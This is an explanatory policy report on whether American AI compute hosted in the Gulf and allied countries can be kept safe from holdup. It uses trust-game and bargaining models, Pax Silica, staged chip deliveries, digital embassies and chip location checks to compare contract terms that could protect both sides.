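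According to CNN, those who do invest pay more for insurance, and some insurers are reluctant to cover certain risks at all. The Carnegie model's short-war scenario, in which a UAE site is slightly less valuable than an American one, includes war insurance at an assumed 0.5% of capital spending a year, or $150 million for Stargate UAE. That premium covers the expected losses only if the annual chance of total destruction is below 1 in 200, which looks optimistic after what happened to Amazon. At 1.2%, insurance for a similar cluster in Saudi Arabia would cost about $370 million a year, enough to cancel its savings from paying the Saudi price for electricity instead of the American average.

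If the risk of attack keeps American companies from buying property in the Gulf, the hosts will own more of the clusters there. A break would then hurt Washington less and the hosts more. Iran's attacks may therefore strengthen Washington's position against its own partners, at least while those partners still want American chips. But some Gulf money is going to other suppliers. Just Security notes that the Emirati fund MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data center built around the French AI company Mistral, and that Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing company.

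## Does mutual exposure hold a coalition together when AI is advancing fast?

Emirati money is invested in a Paris data center, and there are American data centers in the UAE, Canada and elsewhere, so a government that breaks a promise to one partner has to consider how the others will react. That could make a coalition steadier than any of the bilateral deals inside it and give a group of hosts more leverage than any of them has alone. Much depends on how quickly AI improves, because a government may no longer find a promise worth keeping once the technology is far more powerful.

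### The case for a coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a "democratic compute coalition", a loose network of partners with no formal organization. Members would approve each other's data centers faster, invest together in weak parts of the supply chain such as critical minerals, and share research on AI safety and security. Together, the United States, its main allies and India generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. The coalition would still work with the Gulf states, but the researchers warn against relying on them too heavily, because of the region's wars and its governments' ties to China.

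They expect American investment to give the partners "a greater stake in its success". Washington would have a stake too, because Japan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment for producing advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea have the factories. A host that broke with the United States might therefore lose suppliers in several countries, while the United States could lose chips and equipment it can't quickly replace.

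The repeated trust game from earlier shows how additional partners can deter cheating. Cheating brought a one-time gain of 6, and an impatient player, with a δ of 0.2, valued future business with one partner at only 2.5, so that player would cheat. But if three partners would all stop dealing with a cheater, cheating any one of them puts future business worth 7.5 at risk. That is more than the gain from cheating, so the player keeps the promise even without a hostage.

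This protection is lopsided. A Gulf host has only one owner state to cheat, but the United States can cheat every host on the same day. With three hosts, it would gain 18 and lose 7.5, compared with 6 and 2.5 for one host. The ratio is the same, so adding hosts does not deter it any more. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 hit all foreign users at once in this way. A coalition may therefore restrain its smaller members better than its leader.

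### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure the supply chains behind AI, is the closest existing thing to such a coalition. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. They included Qatar, the UAE and the EU, for which the European Commission signed in June. Paraguay became the 26th in October, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026).

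Canada attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest but is not a member, although the Carnegie model ranks it among the best places to build. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists Canada's absence among the common criticisms of the initiative. Others are that it is unfocused, centered on the United States and not binding.

On November 15, 2026, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to cooperate against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the UAE and Qatar were among them. The declaration bears directly on hosted compute because one of the owner state's main fears is that chips or model weights will leak to China. It also provides for five working groups, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement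 on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no treaty-like obligations.

Members have put little money at risk through Pax Silica itself. In March the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a fund for the initiative, less than 1% of the cost of Stargate UAE. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

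Membership in Pax Silica did not protect countries in June either, because the order against Anthropic made no exception for members. The EU still joined two weeks later, which suggests that governments value a place in the group. But they may have joined because they feared exclusion rather than because they trusted Washington to keep its promises.

### Do costly commitments bring partners along?

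If a host seized an American cluster, Washington would want other countries to stop supplying it. Sanctions offer some evidence on whether they would. One government usually organizes sanctions, and the others are tempted to keep trading while it bears the cost. The leader can threaten reluctant governments or offer them rewards, but this works only if they believe it will follow through.

In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993), the political scientist Lisa Martin studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. She argued that backing down would hurt a leader politically if the leader had chosen expensive sanctions or acted through an international institution. Political scientists call this harm an audience cost, and it makes the leader's threats and offers more believable. In the data, expensive sanctions coincided with high levels of cooperation.

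The 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline shows what happens without that belief. American companies lobbied against their own government's sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them, so European governments had little reason to fear a trade war. The United States also kept selling grain to the Soviet Union while asking Europeans to give up their pipeline contracts.

Martin's study supports the stabilizing case only indirectly. It shows that costs and cooperation rise together, but an outrageous act by the target could raise both. Martin also notes that the data exclude sanctions nobody was willing to lead. The statistical model's predictions of how many countries would join were so uncertain that the range around each one extended down to a single country. Sanctions also target outsiders, whereas a compute coalition would have to discipline its own members.

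By Martin's reasoning, a signed declaration should persuade nobody, and a data center abroad should be more persuasive to partners. But American companies, rather than the government that makes the promises, pay for the data centers. A president who abandoned a host state would anger shareholders, but would probably face a smaller audience cost than one who abandoned a policy that had already hurt voters.

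### One, three or ten hosts

The opposing case starts from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who use a comparison with OPEC to argue that even a single-digit share of world supply gives a host leverage. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will probably use more than 100 GW by 2030. The Abu Dhabi campus, at its full 5 GW, could then account for almost 5% of that.

Spreading clusters over more countries is an obvious defense. The example below shows how it changes the bargain, on these assumptions:

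- American companies own 10 GW of new clusters abroad, divided equally among the hosts.
- Each gigawatt earns about $16 billion in its first year after running costs, as in the earlier example of aging chips, or $4 billion in three months.
- The companies have 1 GW of spare capacity at home, which can cover an outage of up to three months.
- A permanent break costs the American side $44 billion per gigawatt and the host $4 billion, the earlier figures for a new cluster that an American company paid for.

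| Number of hosts | Earnings lost if one host shuts down for three months | American loss from a permanent break with one host | That host's loss from the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 billion | $440 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $9 billion | $147 billion | $13 billion |
| 10 | $0 | $44 billion | $4 billion |

Spreading compute across more hosts reduces each host's holdup power faster than it reduces each host's share of capacity. With three hosts, each has a third of the capacity but only about a quarter of the power to cause losses that a single host would have, because the same gigawatt of spare capacity covers a larger part of any outage. With ten hosts, none can cause any losses alone in a short dispute.

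Adding hosts also weakens each bond. Suppose Washington could gain $60 billion by breaking its promise to a host, perhaps by winning an unrelated political dispute. With one host or three, the break would cost Washington more than it gained. With ten, breaking with any one host would cost only $44 billion, so Washington would profit. Each host's own promise is also less secure, because the host risks $4 billion rather than the $40 billion a single host would risk.

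Some temptations shrink with the size of the host's cluster. If Washington only wanted to take back the chips, a host with a tenth of them would offer a tenth of the prize, and its bond would be as effective as before. Dispersal harms trust most when the dispute is about something whose value doesn't depend on the cluster's size, such as a United Nations vote or a military base.

The hosts could make up for the weaker bonds by acting together. If all ten would break with Washington after it cheated one of them, Washington would again risk $440 billion. But they could also use that coordination to demand more.

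### When could hosts act together?

Hosts that shut down together would regain the leverage they lost through dispersal. In the example, one of the ten hosts acting alone would achieve nothing, because the spare gigawatt would cover the loss. Two shutting down together would cost the companies $4 billion over three months, and all ten would cost them $36 billion.

No host wants to shut down first, because it would give up its 10% of the earnings, or $400 million per gigawatt over three months, while hosts that stayed open would keep their income and might attract its customers. OPEC members are similarly tempted to produce more than they agreed to, but they can sell the oil later, whereas idle computing time is lost. A cartel would be especially expensive for a host like Saudi Arabia that owns its chips, since it would lose most of the earnings instead of a tenth.

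Joint action is therefore most likely when a few hosts have most of the capacity, nobody else has much to spare, and each host can see whether the others have shut down, which they can check fairly easily from power use. The hosts would also need a demand that benefits all of them. A promise not to cut off access to AI models would do so, but an extra allotment of chips would make them compete with each other when chips are scarce.

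The June shutdown gave many countries the same grievance, and the G7 and the EU responded as groups. But they asked for access, and no published source seems to report that any of them threatened American data centers. Washington also encourages separate deals, such as the "AI Acceleration Partnership" it runs with the UAE alongside Pax Silica, reported in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). A host that has its own deal with Washington has more to lose by joining the others.

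Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that American neglect could lead middle powers to form countervailing blocs. France and the UAE are already planning a joint AI data center worth more than $30 billion. Such a project would make the partners less dependent on American companies, but they would still be subject to American export law because the project needs chips.

### Why a shift in power can break a good agreement

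The calculations so far assume that the balance between the partners stays the same. Theories of war explain what can go wrong when both sides expect it to change. Applying these theories to data centers is an inference, and a break between the partners would be a seizure or a cutoff, which would not have to involve fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100. The stronger would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 from fighting, whoever won. The stronger state can expect 50 from a war and the weaker one 30, so both do better with any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. Rational governments should always be able to find such a settlement, but Fearon concluded that they fail mainly for two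 reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to bluff about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement.

The second reason is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep that promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, surprise attacks by states that gain from striking first, and disputes over things that will affect future power. Powell's examples of such disputes include the one over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938.

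Rapid AI progress could undo a hosting deal even when both sides would gain from keeping it. Suppose the deal will bring the two sides a total of $10 billion this year and $10 billion next year. If the host breaks it now, while the owner badly needs its site, the host can get $14 billion and leave the owner with $2 billion. That would waste $4 billion of the $20 billion total, so the two ought to agree. But by next year the owner will have better AI and other sites, and will need to leave the host only $1 billion. Even if the owner gave up the whole $10 billion this year, the host would end up with $11 billion, which is less than the $14 billion it can get now, so it breaks the deal.

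The owner could offer another $3 billion or more in advance. But the host could then take the money and break the deal anyway, unless the risk of losing a hostage of its own deterred it.

The choice of where to build resembles Powell's third kind of dispute, because a large new cluster gives its host more leverage in every later negotiation and the host can't convincingly promise never to use it. Washington may therefore refuse a site that would make money for everyone. Holdup can also stop a good project, but here the owner government fears losing power as well as income.

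In these models, the rising state has good reason to be patient because it will be stronger later. If AI mainly increased American power, the owner state would then be the safer partner. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan pose a difficulty for the prediction that rising states will be patient, since both were weak but rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway.

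*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk that a rival will attack preemptively. A Gulf host would be very unlikely to attack the United States, but it might use its leverage early if it expected to lose it within two years.

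### When a partner expects the trade to end

In his theory of trade expectations, published in 1996, Dale Copeland argued that economic dependence discourages war only while a state expects the trade to continue. If the state expects to lose the trade, dependence makes war more likely, because the state faces a large loss even if it stays at peace. Japan relied heavily on American oil, and after the United States cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, Japanese leaders chose to attack while their reserves lasted. In 2022, Russia similarly had reason to expect its gas trade with Europe to shrink.

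The trust game gives the same result. With a δ of 0.5, future business is worth 10 today, which is more than the 6 the trustee would gain by cheating. If the trustee comes to believe the relationship has a 50% chance of ending each year even without cheating, its effective δ falls to 0.25. Future business is then worth only 3.3, so the trustee cheats.

American policy gives hosts some reason to doubt that the chips will keep coming. G42's exemption from chip licenses expires in April 2027 unless Washington acts, and President Trump was considering a ban on American AI data centers abroad. The deadline and the possible ban may both help Washington win concessions. But a host convinced that the chips would stop coming would have little left to protect by cooperating.

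### A fixed hostage and a growing prize

A partnership can also fail because the reward for cheating grows. In the earlier notation, a promise holds if the hostage and the value of future business together cover the temptation:

H + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Suppose the hostage is worth 7 and δ is again 0.5, so future business adds 10. The temptation starts at 6 and doubles every year, while everything else stays the same.

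| Year | Gain from cheating | Hostage plus future business | Hostage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 17 | 7 |
| 1 | 12 | 17 | 7 |
| 2 | 24 | 17 | 7 |

Both sides can see that the promise, which appears safe until year 2, will fail then and that the trustor will stop trusting. In year 1, the trustee therefore has no future business to protect, and the hostage of 7 is too small to deter cheating that gains 12. The agreement lasts only through year 0, when it depends entirely on the hostage.

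A data center is a weaker hostage than an asset of fixed value, because its chips lose value every year. An operator can add new chips, but its exposure would have to grow as fast as the temptation to defect. If that temptation doubled every year, a hostage worth $30 billion at the start would have to be worth $240 billion after three years.

For the owner, the quantity that grows this fast might be the advantage of keeping a new model, or the chips to run it, away from everyone else. For the host, it might be the price a rival state would pay for stolen weights, or the concessions an American developer would make to avoid losing its lead. No published source seems to measure either, so the doubling is only an illustration. AI progress itself is easier to measure.

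### What could a three-month interruption cost?

METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

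A developer that lost three months would miss 3/3.6, or 0.83, of a doubling. When a rival reached 27 hours, the delayed developer would be at 27/2^0.83, or about 15 hours. The table compares this with the slower rate of progress that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

| Time horizons double every | Developer three months behind a 27-hour rival | Developer a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 15 hours | 3 hours |
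| 7 months | 20 hours | 8 hours |

These figures assume that all of the developer's progress stopped, which is close to a worst case. If it lost a cluster with a fifth of its computing power and its progress slowed by a fifth, after three months it would be about 18 days behind, with a time horizon of 24 hours. Losing the only cluster large enough for its next training run would be much more serious.

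The measurements are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported wide margins of error, noted that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The tasks are mostly in software, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much.

The Carnegie model puts the loss from a three-month delay at $178 million, a figure that would be the same in a slow-moving industry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a further loss that grows with the pace of progress, because a better model brings in more customers and also helps its developer build the next one. A host that could interrupt a major training run would therefore hold a hostage whose value rose as AI sped up. This would make the owner's promise to the host more credible, but it would also tempt the host to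 demand more.

### Keeping training at home

The owner state can respond by training its most advanced models at home and using foreign sites for inference. American policy already leans this way. CSIS describes a strategy of concentrating AI power in the United States while spreading American technology through partners, with the Gulf states as "deployment nodes".

Inference is harder to keep at home than training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect customers to want computing power nearby for uses that need fast replies, such as industrial robots and live translation, and many countries require companies to process some data within their borders. Training and inference also overlap, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results. Generating those attempts is a form of inference, so a foreign cluster could contribute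 to training without hosting the main training run.

If the division held, a host that shut down its clusters could deprive American companies of income and customers, but could no longer delay their next model by much. The host's own ministries and businesses would probably suffer more than those companies. Holdup would become a dispute about money, and the owner would be under little pressure to settle quickly.

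The owner's promise would lose support for the same reason. The buildings, chips and inference income that remained abroad would be the fixed hostage in the table above, worth roughly what they cost and earned however valuable it became to be ahead in AI. Only one asset could have grown in value along with Washington's temptation to cut the host off, and Washington would have kept that asset out of the host's reach.

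Model weights are a partial exception. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, a company usually has to put a copy there, and a copy of a leading model might be very valuable to a rival. But weights are a poor hostage because the host can copy them without the owner's knowledge, and the owner can't undo that by keeping its promises. The owner is more likely to send only older models abroad, which would reduce both the risk and the tie between the two states.

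### Would slower change keep the partners together?

The argument about a growing prize depends on AI's effects arriving quickly, and some researchers doubt they will. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving rapidly, but argue the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

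If they are right, a lead of a few months matters less, because a hospital or ministry may take years to make use of a new model. The two sides would also have decades of business to look forward to. Growth of this kind can strengthen a promise. If the gains from cooperation and the temptation both grow by a factor of G each year, future business is worth:

δG(R − P)/(1 − δG)

For the impatient player with a δ of 0.2, doubling every year raises the value of future business from 2.5 to 6.7, which exceeds the initial temptation of 6. The temptation and the value of future business then double together, so the promise continues to hold without any hostage. Fast growth helps when the partners expect to share in it, but it is dangerous when the gain from cheating grows faster than what they can earn together.

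There are two problems with relying on AI's benefits to arrive slowly, as Kapoor and his coauthors expect. First, AI companies are among the quickest to adopt their own products, so a lead could compound inside a developer long before it changed the wider economy. METR's tests cover much of the software work that such companies do. Second, governments act on what they believe. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, called the AI race "a fundamental struggle for the architecture of the 21st century" in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. Officials who think that way may consider a few months' lead worth a broken partnership, even if the benefits do arrive slowly.

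How the partners share the gains also matters. If a host's economy gains from each new generation of models, it has a reason to wait for the next one, however fast AI advances. It has much less reason to wait if it receives only rent and older models, which is more likely when it hosts only inference work.

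## Which terms could protect both sides from holdup?

The two governments can choose the terms of their agreements, though they can't control how fast AI improves. A useful term makes at least one side's promise more believable and is acceptable to both. Every term can also fail in some way. Most published proposals aim to keep chips away from China, and no published source seems to compare these terms as protection against holdup, so much of the comparison here is inference.

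### Matched investment

The UAE's promise to finance American data centers at least as large as its own puts Emirati property within reach of American law. In October 2025 Washington approved several billion dollars in Nvidia chip sales for American companies' projects in the UAE only after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). The same month, the Emirati state fund Mubadala joined a $1.4 billion investment in Crusoe, which builds data centers in Texas and Wyoming, according to UAE Preferred, a website on Emirati business.

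Matching costs the UAE little if the investments earn a normal return. It makes the UAE's promises more credible, because Washington could freeze the property, but it doesn't make Washington's promise to keep supplying chips more credible. If Emirati companies also pay for the campus at home, matching doubles the UAE's exposure and leaves American exposure unchanged.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes the two sides' contributions as dollar for dollar, but equal sums can differ in their value as hostages. In the earlier two-sided game, each side could gain 6 by cheating, and a cheater kept whatever it held. A seized American cluster in the Gulf might be worth a quarter of its value to the host, while a seized data center in Texas would be worth nearly its full value to the United States. To deter cheating, the American hostage must then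 be worth at least 6 more than the Emirati one, which rules out any equal exchange. The Emirati hostage must be worth at least 6 plus a quarter of the American one. The smallest amounts that meet both conditions are 16 for the Americans and 10 for the Emiratis.

An exchange of 8 for 8 would be enough if Washington could only freeze the Texas property and gained nothing by doing so. American law makes outright confiscation difficult in peacetime, because the Supreme Court held in 1931 that the constitutional right to compensation covers the property of friendly foreigners. This limit on what Washington can take makes matched investment work better.

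### Staged deliveries

The UAE already receives chips in stages. The preliminary deal for 500,000 chips a year was to run until at least 2027, with a possible extension to 2030, according to TechInformed. The first permits excluded G42, which was to get 20% of later chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that long negotiations with the Commerce Department held up G42's licenses. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which announced the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain, promised continuous monitoring but did not publish the security and reporting requirements.

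The following example compares one large delivery with four smaller ones for a 1 GW cluster. It assumes:

- The host pays $10 billion for buildings and power. An American company pays $20 billion for the chips and owns them.
- As in the earlier example of aging chips, they earn $38 billion over four years ($16 billion, $9 billion, $7 billion and $6 billion). For simplicity, the company keeps it all.
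- If the American side breaks its promise, the host loses the value of every hall it has built. If the host breaks its promise, the American side loses the chips' remaining earnings.
- With four deliveries, the chips arrive a year apart, and the host builds a quarter of the halls for each.

| Moment | Host's possible loss, one delivery | American possible loss, one delivery | Host's possible loss, four deliveries | American possible loss, four deliveries |
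|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any chips arrive | $10 billion | $0 | $2.5 billion | $0 |
| Just after the first delivery | $10 billion | $38 billion | $2.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 1 year later | $10 billion | $22 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| 2 years later | $10 billion | $13 billion | $7.5 billion | $18 billion |
| 3 years later | $10 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

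Delivering the chips in stages cuts the American side's maximum loss from $38 billion to $20 billion, because the first chips are old by the time the last arrive. The host can still lose $10 billion, but only after Washington has kept its promise four times. Until then, the host never has more than $2.5 billion of empty halls.

Spreading out deliveries causes delay, and in the Carnegie model a year's delay costs about $5.4 billion per gigawatt. Spreading deliveries over three years would cost about $8 billion. Deliveries three months apart would cost only about $2 billion, but the chips would hardly have aged, and the American side could lose up to $32 billion.

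Staging deliveries can fail at the last delivery, when the host has no more chips to wait for. The need to replace chips reduces this risk, because another delivery is always due as long as both sides expect the partnership to continue.

Staging also fails if one side alone decides whether the other has complied. Under the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days whether to add a company to the approved list. That limits delay, but the rule sets no fixed test that would entitle a company to approval. Washington could hold back a delivery to win an unrelated concession and cite security as the reason.

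A War on the Rocks article proposed automatic "snapbacks", which would reduce a site's computing allowance if banned suppliers or staff gained access and restore the allowance once the host fixed the problem. An automatic penalty is more believable than one that officials must choose to impose. It also limits officials to the penalty in the contract, provided that someone other than the US government can confirm the violation.

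### Joint ownership

If Americans and Emiratis own a company together, a seizure or a chip cutoff hurts investors on both sides. Microsoft's stake in G42 came with a board seat. In September 2026, G42 executives were considering selling a majority stake to American companies or creating a new company based in the United States, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

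The host would bear most of the burden, by giving up control of a leading national company. In return, TNW argues, ownership "converts a licence into a property right" that needs no renewal. The June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests otherwise, because Anthropic was already American. American owners would lobby against a cutoff but couldn't veto it.

A sale would also change who has reason to keep their promises. Suppose G42 had $30 billion of assets that depended on American chips, all owned by Emiratis. If the owners sold 51% to American investors for cash, they could lose only $14.7 billion if the two countries broke their agreement, and the investors could lose $15.3 billion. Washington's promise would become more believable and the UAE's less so, unless the UAE put the cash into property in the United States.

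### Treaties, arbitration and insurance

An investment treaty lets a foreign company take a host government to an international arbitration panel instead of the host's own courts. Most of these treaties forbid a government to seize property without compensation or to treat investors unfairly. They make the host's promises more believable but limit its freedom to change its laws.

The United States has no investment treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia that would let American companies bring arbitration claims against those states. American companies also lost the right to bring most new claims of this kind against Canada when the USMCA replaced NAFTA. A company can sometimes gain treaty protection by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host, as Britain does with the UAE. It can also write an arbitration clause into its contract with the host.

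Arbitration usually takes several years, so a company that lost a new cluster might win its case only around the time it would have replaced the chips. The panel can award money but can rarely get the cluster back, and the host may not pay. Spain refused for years to pay most of the awards against it over renewable energy, and investors went to foreign courts to look for Spanish property to seize.

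Treaties give the host much less protection against a chip cutoff. Modern American investment treaties usually exempt any measure a government considers necessary for its essential security, and the US government justifies its chip controls on those grounds.

Political risk insurance pays a company if a government seizes its property or, under some policies, if war destroys it. The US government's insurer, the International Development Finance Corporation, has advertised cover of up to $1 billion, about 3% of the cost of Stargate UAE. Its mandate also favors countries poorer than the UAE. A large cluster would need many private insurers as well.

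Although insurance does not bind the host directly, a government insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the company's case against the host, so a seizure becomes a dispute between two governments. Insurance also helps with the problem that companies own the compute held hostage while the US government makes the promise, because American taxpayers would bear part of the loss.

### Digital embassies

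A digital embassy, or data embassy, is a data center in one country that holds another country's data under immunity like an embassy's. Two are based on agreements with Luxembourg. Estonia signed the first on June 20, 2017, so that its government could keep working if a cyberattack or disaster disabled its data centers at home, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation.

Under the *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022) between the governments of Estonia and Luxembourg, Estonia owns the equipment and Luxembourg must provide premises in full working order. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it in November 2022. The Monaco agreement protects the premises from search, requisition and seizure by creditors, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022).

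Such an agreement strengthens the host's promise not to seize the machines or read the data. It also makes it harder for the host to use data rules to tie customers to the site. In return, the host gives up jurisdiction over part of its territory, which is a far larger concession for a gigawatt campus than for a room of backup servers.

CSIS described the Emirati and Saudi versions as proposals. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. Neither Luxembourg agreement covers a commercial AI cluster, and the governments that made them had almost nothing to gain from a breach.

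Immunity from seizure would not guarantee power or new chips. The Estonian agreement also excuses either side from its duties after an unforeseeable event outside its control. A Gulf host might invoke a similar clause after an Iranian attack, but after 2026 it would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

### Guaranteed access to models

The host also needs a promise from the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate assurances like those they use for energy and defense supplies. The United States would publish its criteria for cutting off a model, consult its partners first, exempt allies where possible and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. They also advise customers to ask for notice and a transition period in their contracts.

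A notice period can prevent most of the damage from a cutoff. A ministry that needs 30 days to move its work to another model would lose service for almost a month if it got only 90 minutes' notice, but 30 days' notice would let it switch without a gap. However, Washington would lose its quickest form of pressure and might be unable to act against a security flaw in time. One compromise would let it suspend a model for a few days in an emergency but require notice for anything longer.

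The company can't guarantee access on its own, because it must obey its government's orders. No published agreement seems to give a host state a firm right to notice from Washington. A host therefore has reason to keep an open model on its own machines as a backup. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in June 2026 the United States similarly told its own national security agencies to use several suppliers and keep control of their systems.

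### Keeping model weights out of reach

If the weights stay outside the host country, the owner doesn't have to trust the host not to copy them, but the foreign cluster has to run older or open models. In 2024 Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that weights would be significantly harder to secure abroad.

A War on the Rocks article proposed a compromise in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, called a secure enclave. The cluster could then run a model without giving local staff a readable copy, and American auditors could check who had used it. But in October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which broke the protections of leading enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host that seized the building would have.

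### What a location check can verify

A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Dubai gets a reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 km away, would need at least 60 milliseconds. Nvidia developed optional software in 2025 that estimates a chip's location from such delays.

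The location check costs little and makes it easier to believe the host's promise not to move chips to China. It is less useful for detecting moves to neighboring countries, since a 300 km radius around Dubai includes part of Iran. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip could be stolen, broken or disconnected by a damaged cable.

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, warned in Transformer that a Gulf state could keep every chip at home and still rent them to Chinese users over the internet, or train models and send them to China. To address this, G42 is testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the system uses cryptography to track every workload and gives American partners a live view of who is using the chips. No published source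 seems to have tested that description independently.

| Check | What it can verify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | That a responding chip is within a certain distance | Remote users, and what the chip is computing |
| Workload monitoring | Which accounts used the chips, if the records are complete | A front company using an approved account |
| Inspection on site | That the expected machines are in the building | Remote use, and anything that changes after the visit |

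Detailed monitoring reduces the host's privacy, because the records could show the United States what Emirati ministries and companies are doing. Egan recommends privacy-preserving technology to address partners' concerns about sovereignty. Without that technology, monitoring that reassures Washington could make the host feel more exposed.

### When protection weakens a promise

Some of these terms protect an asset so well that it stops working as a hostage. Suppose Washington could gain $30 billion by breaking its promise to a host, but American companies would then lose a cluster they value at $44 billion. If foreign insurers covered half the loss, the American side would lose only $22 billion, and Washington would have reason to break the promise.

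| Term | What it protects | Promise it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights outside the host | The developer's models | Washington's promise to keep supplying the host |
| Private insurance for an American cluster | The company's investment | Washington's promise to keep supplying the host |
| Notice periods and backup models | The host's public services | The host's promise to leave the cluster alone |
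| Small, staged deliveries | Both sides' early spending | Both sides' promises, until more is at stake |

In the staged example, the American side has only $9.5 billion at risk after the first delivery. This protects the chips, but if Washington could gain $12 billion by walking away, the risk of losing $9.5 billion would not deter it, and its promise would be worthless.

One way to limit this problem is to protect each side against accidents and outsiders but not against the consequences of its own government's breach. An insurance policy could cover an Iranian missile strike but exclude a seizure that followed an illegal American cutoff. American companies would then be more willing to build in the Gulf, and Washington would still have something to lose by cheating. But insurers and governments might argue for years about who broke the agreement first.

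### Can any term bind a sovereign state?

Governments can break any of these terms. A host can send soldiers into a digital embassy, and Congress can override a treaty with a later law. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that assurances about access to a vital technology are "never fully credible", even between allies.

But a term doesn't have to make a breach impossible. It only has to make it cost more than it gains, and it can do that partly by making it easier to see. If the other side recognizes a breach with probability d, and the cheater loses its hostage only then, the hostage must satisfy:

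H ≥ (T − R)/d

If a state would gain 6 by cheating, the hostage must be worth 12 when the other side recognizes only half of all breaches, but 6.7 is enough when it recognizes 90%. Better monitoring can therefore make a promise as credible as almost doubling the hostage's value would.

Iran's seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 supports both the objection and the reply. Iran broke one of the clearest rules in international law and ignored a ruling by the International Court of Justice. But the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets, which it could trade for the release of the embassy staff in January 1981.

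The settlement put $1 billion of that money into an account at a Dutch bank, controlled by Algeria's central bank, to pay American companies and citizens who won claims against Iran before a new tribunal. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It eventually stopped doing so on time, but American claimants still received more than $2 billion. The United States and the Gulf states still lack a neutral intermediary like this one, which the United States and Iran agreed on only after the breach.

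The UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States is a more encouraging precedent. The UAE Embassy cites the two countries' nuclear cooperation as part of its record of trust. The UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory in return for access to American nuclear technology, and it has kept that promise. That promise is easier to check than one about a cloud service's customers, and international inspectors visit the UAE's nuclear sites, so neither government has to rely on the other's assurances.

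No comparable body inspects AI clusters. Tim Fist, who researches data center policy, suggested in Transformer that conditions on chip exports could grow into a "chips-for-peace-style" system run by several countries. For now, the US government both writes the conditions for Gulf chips and judges whether the host has met them.
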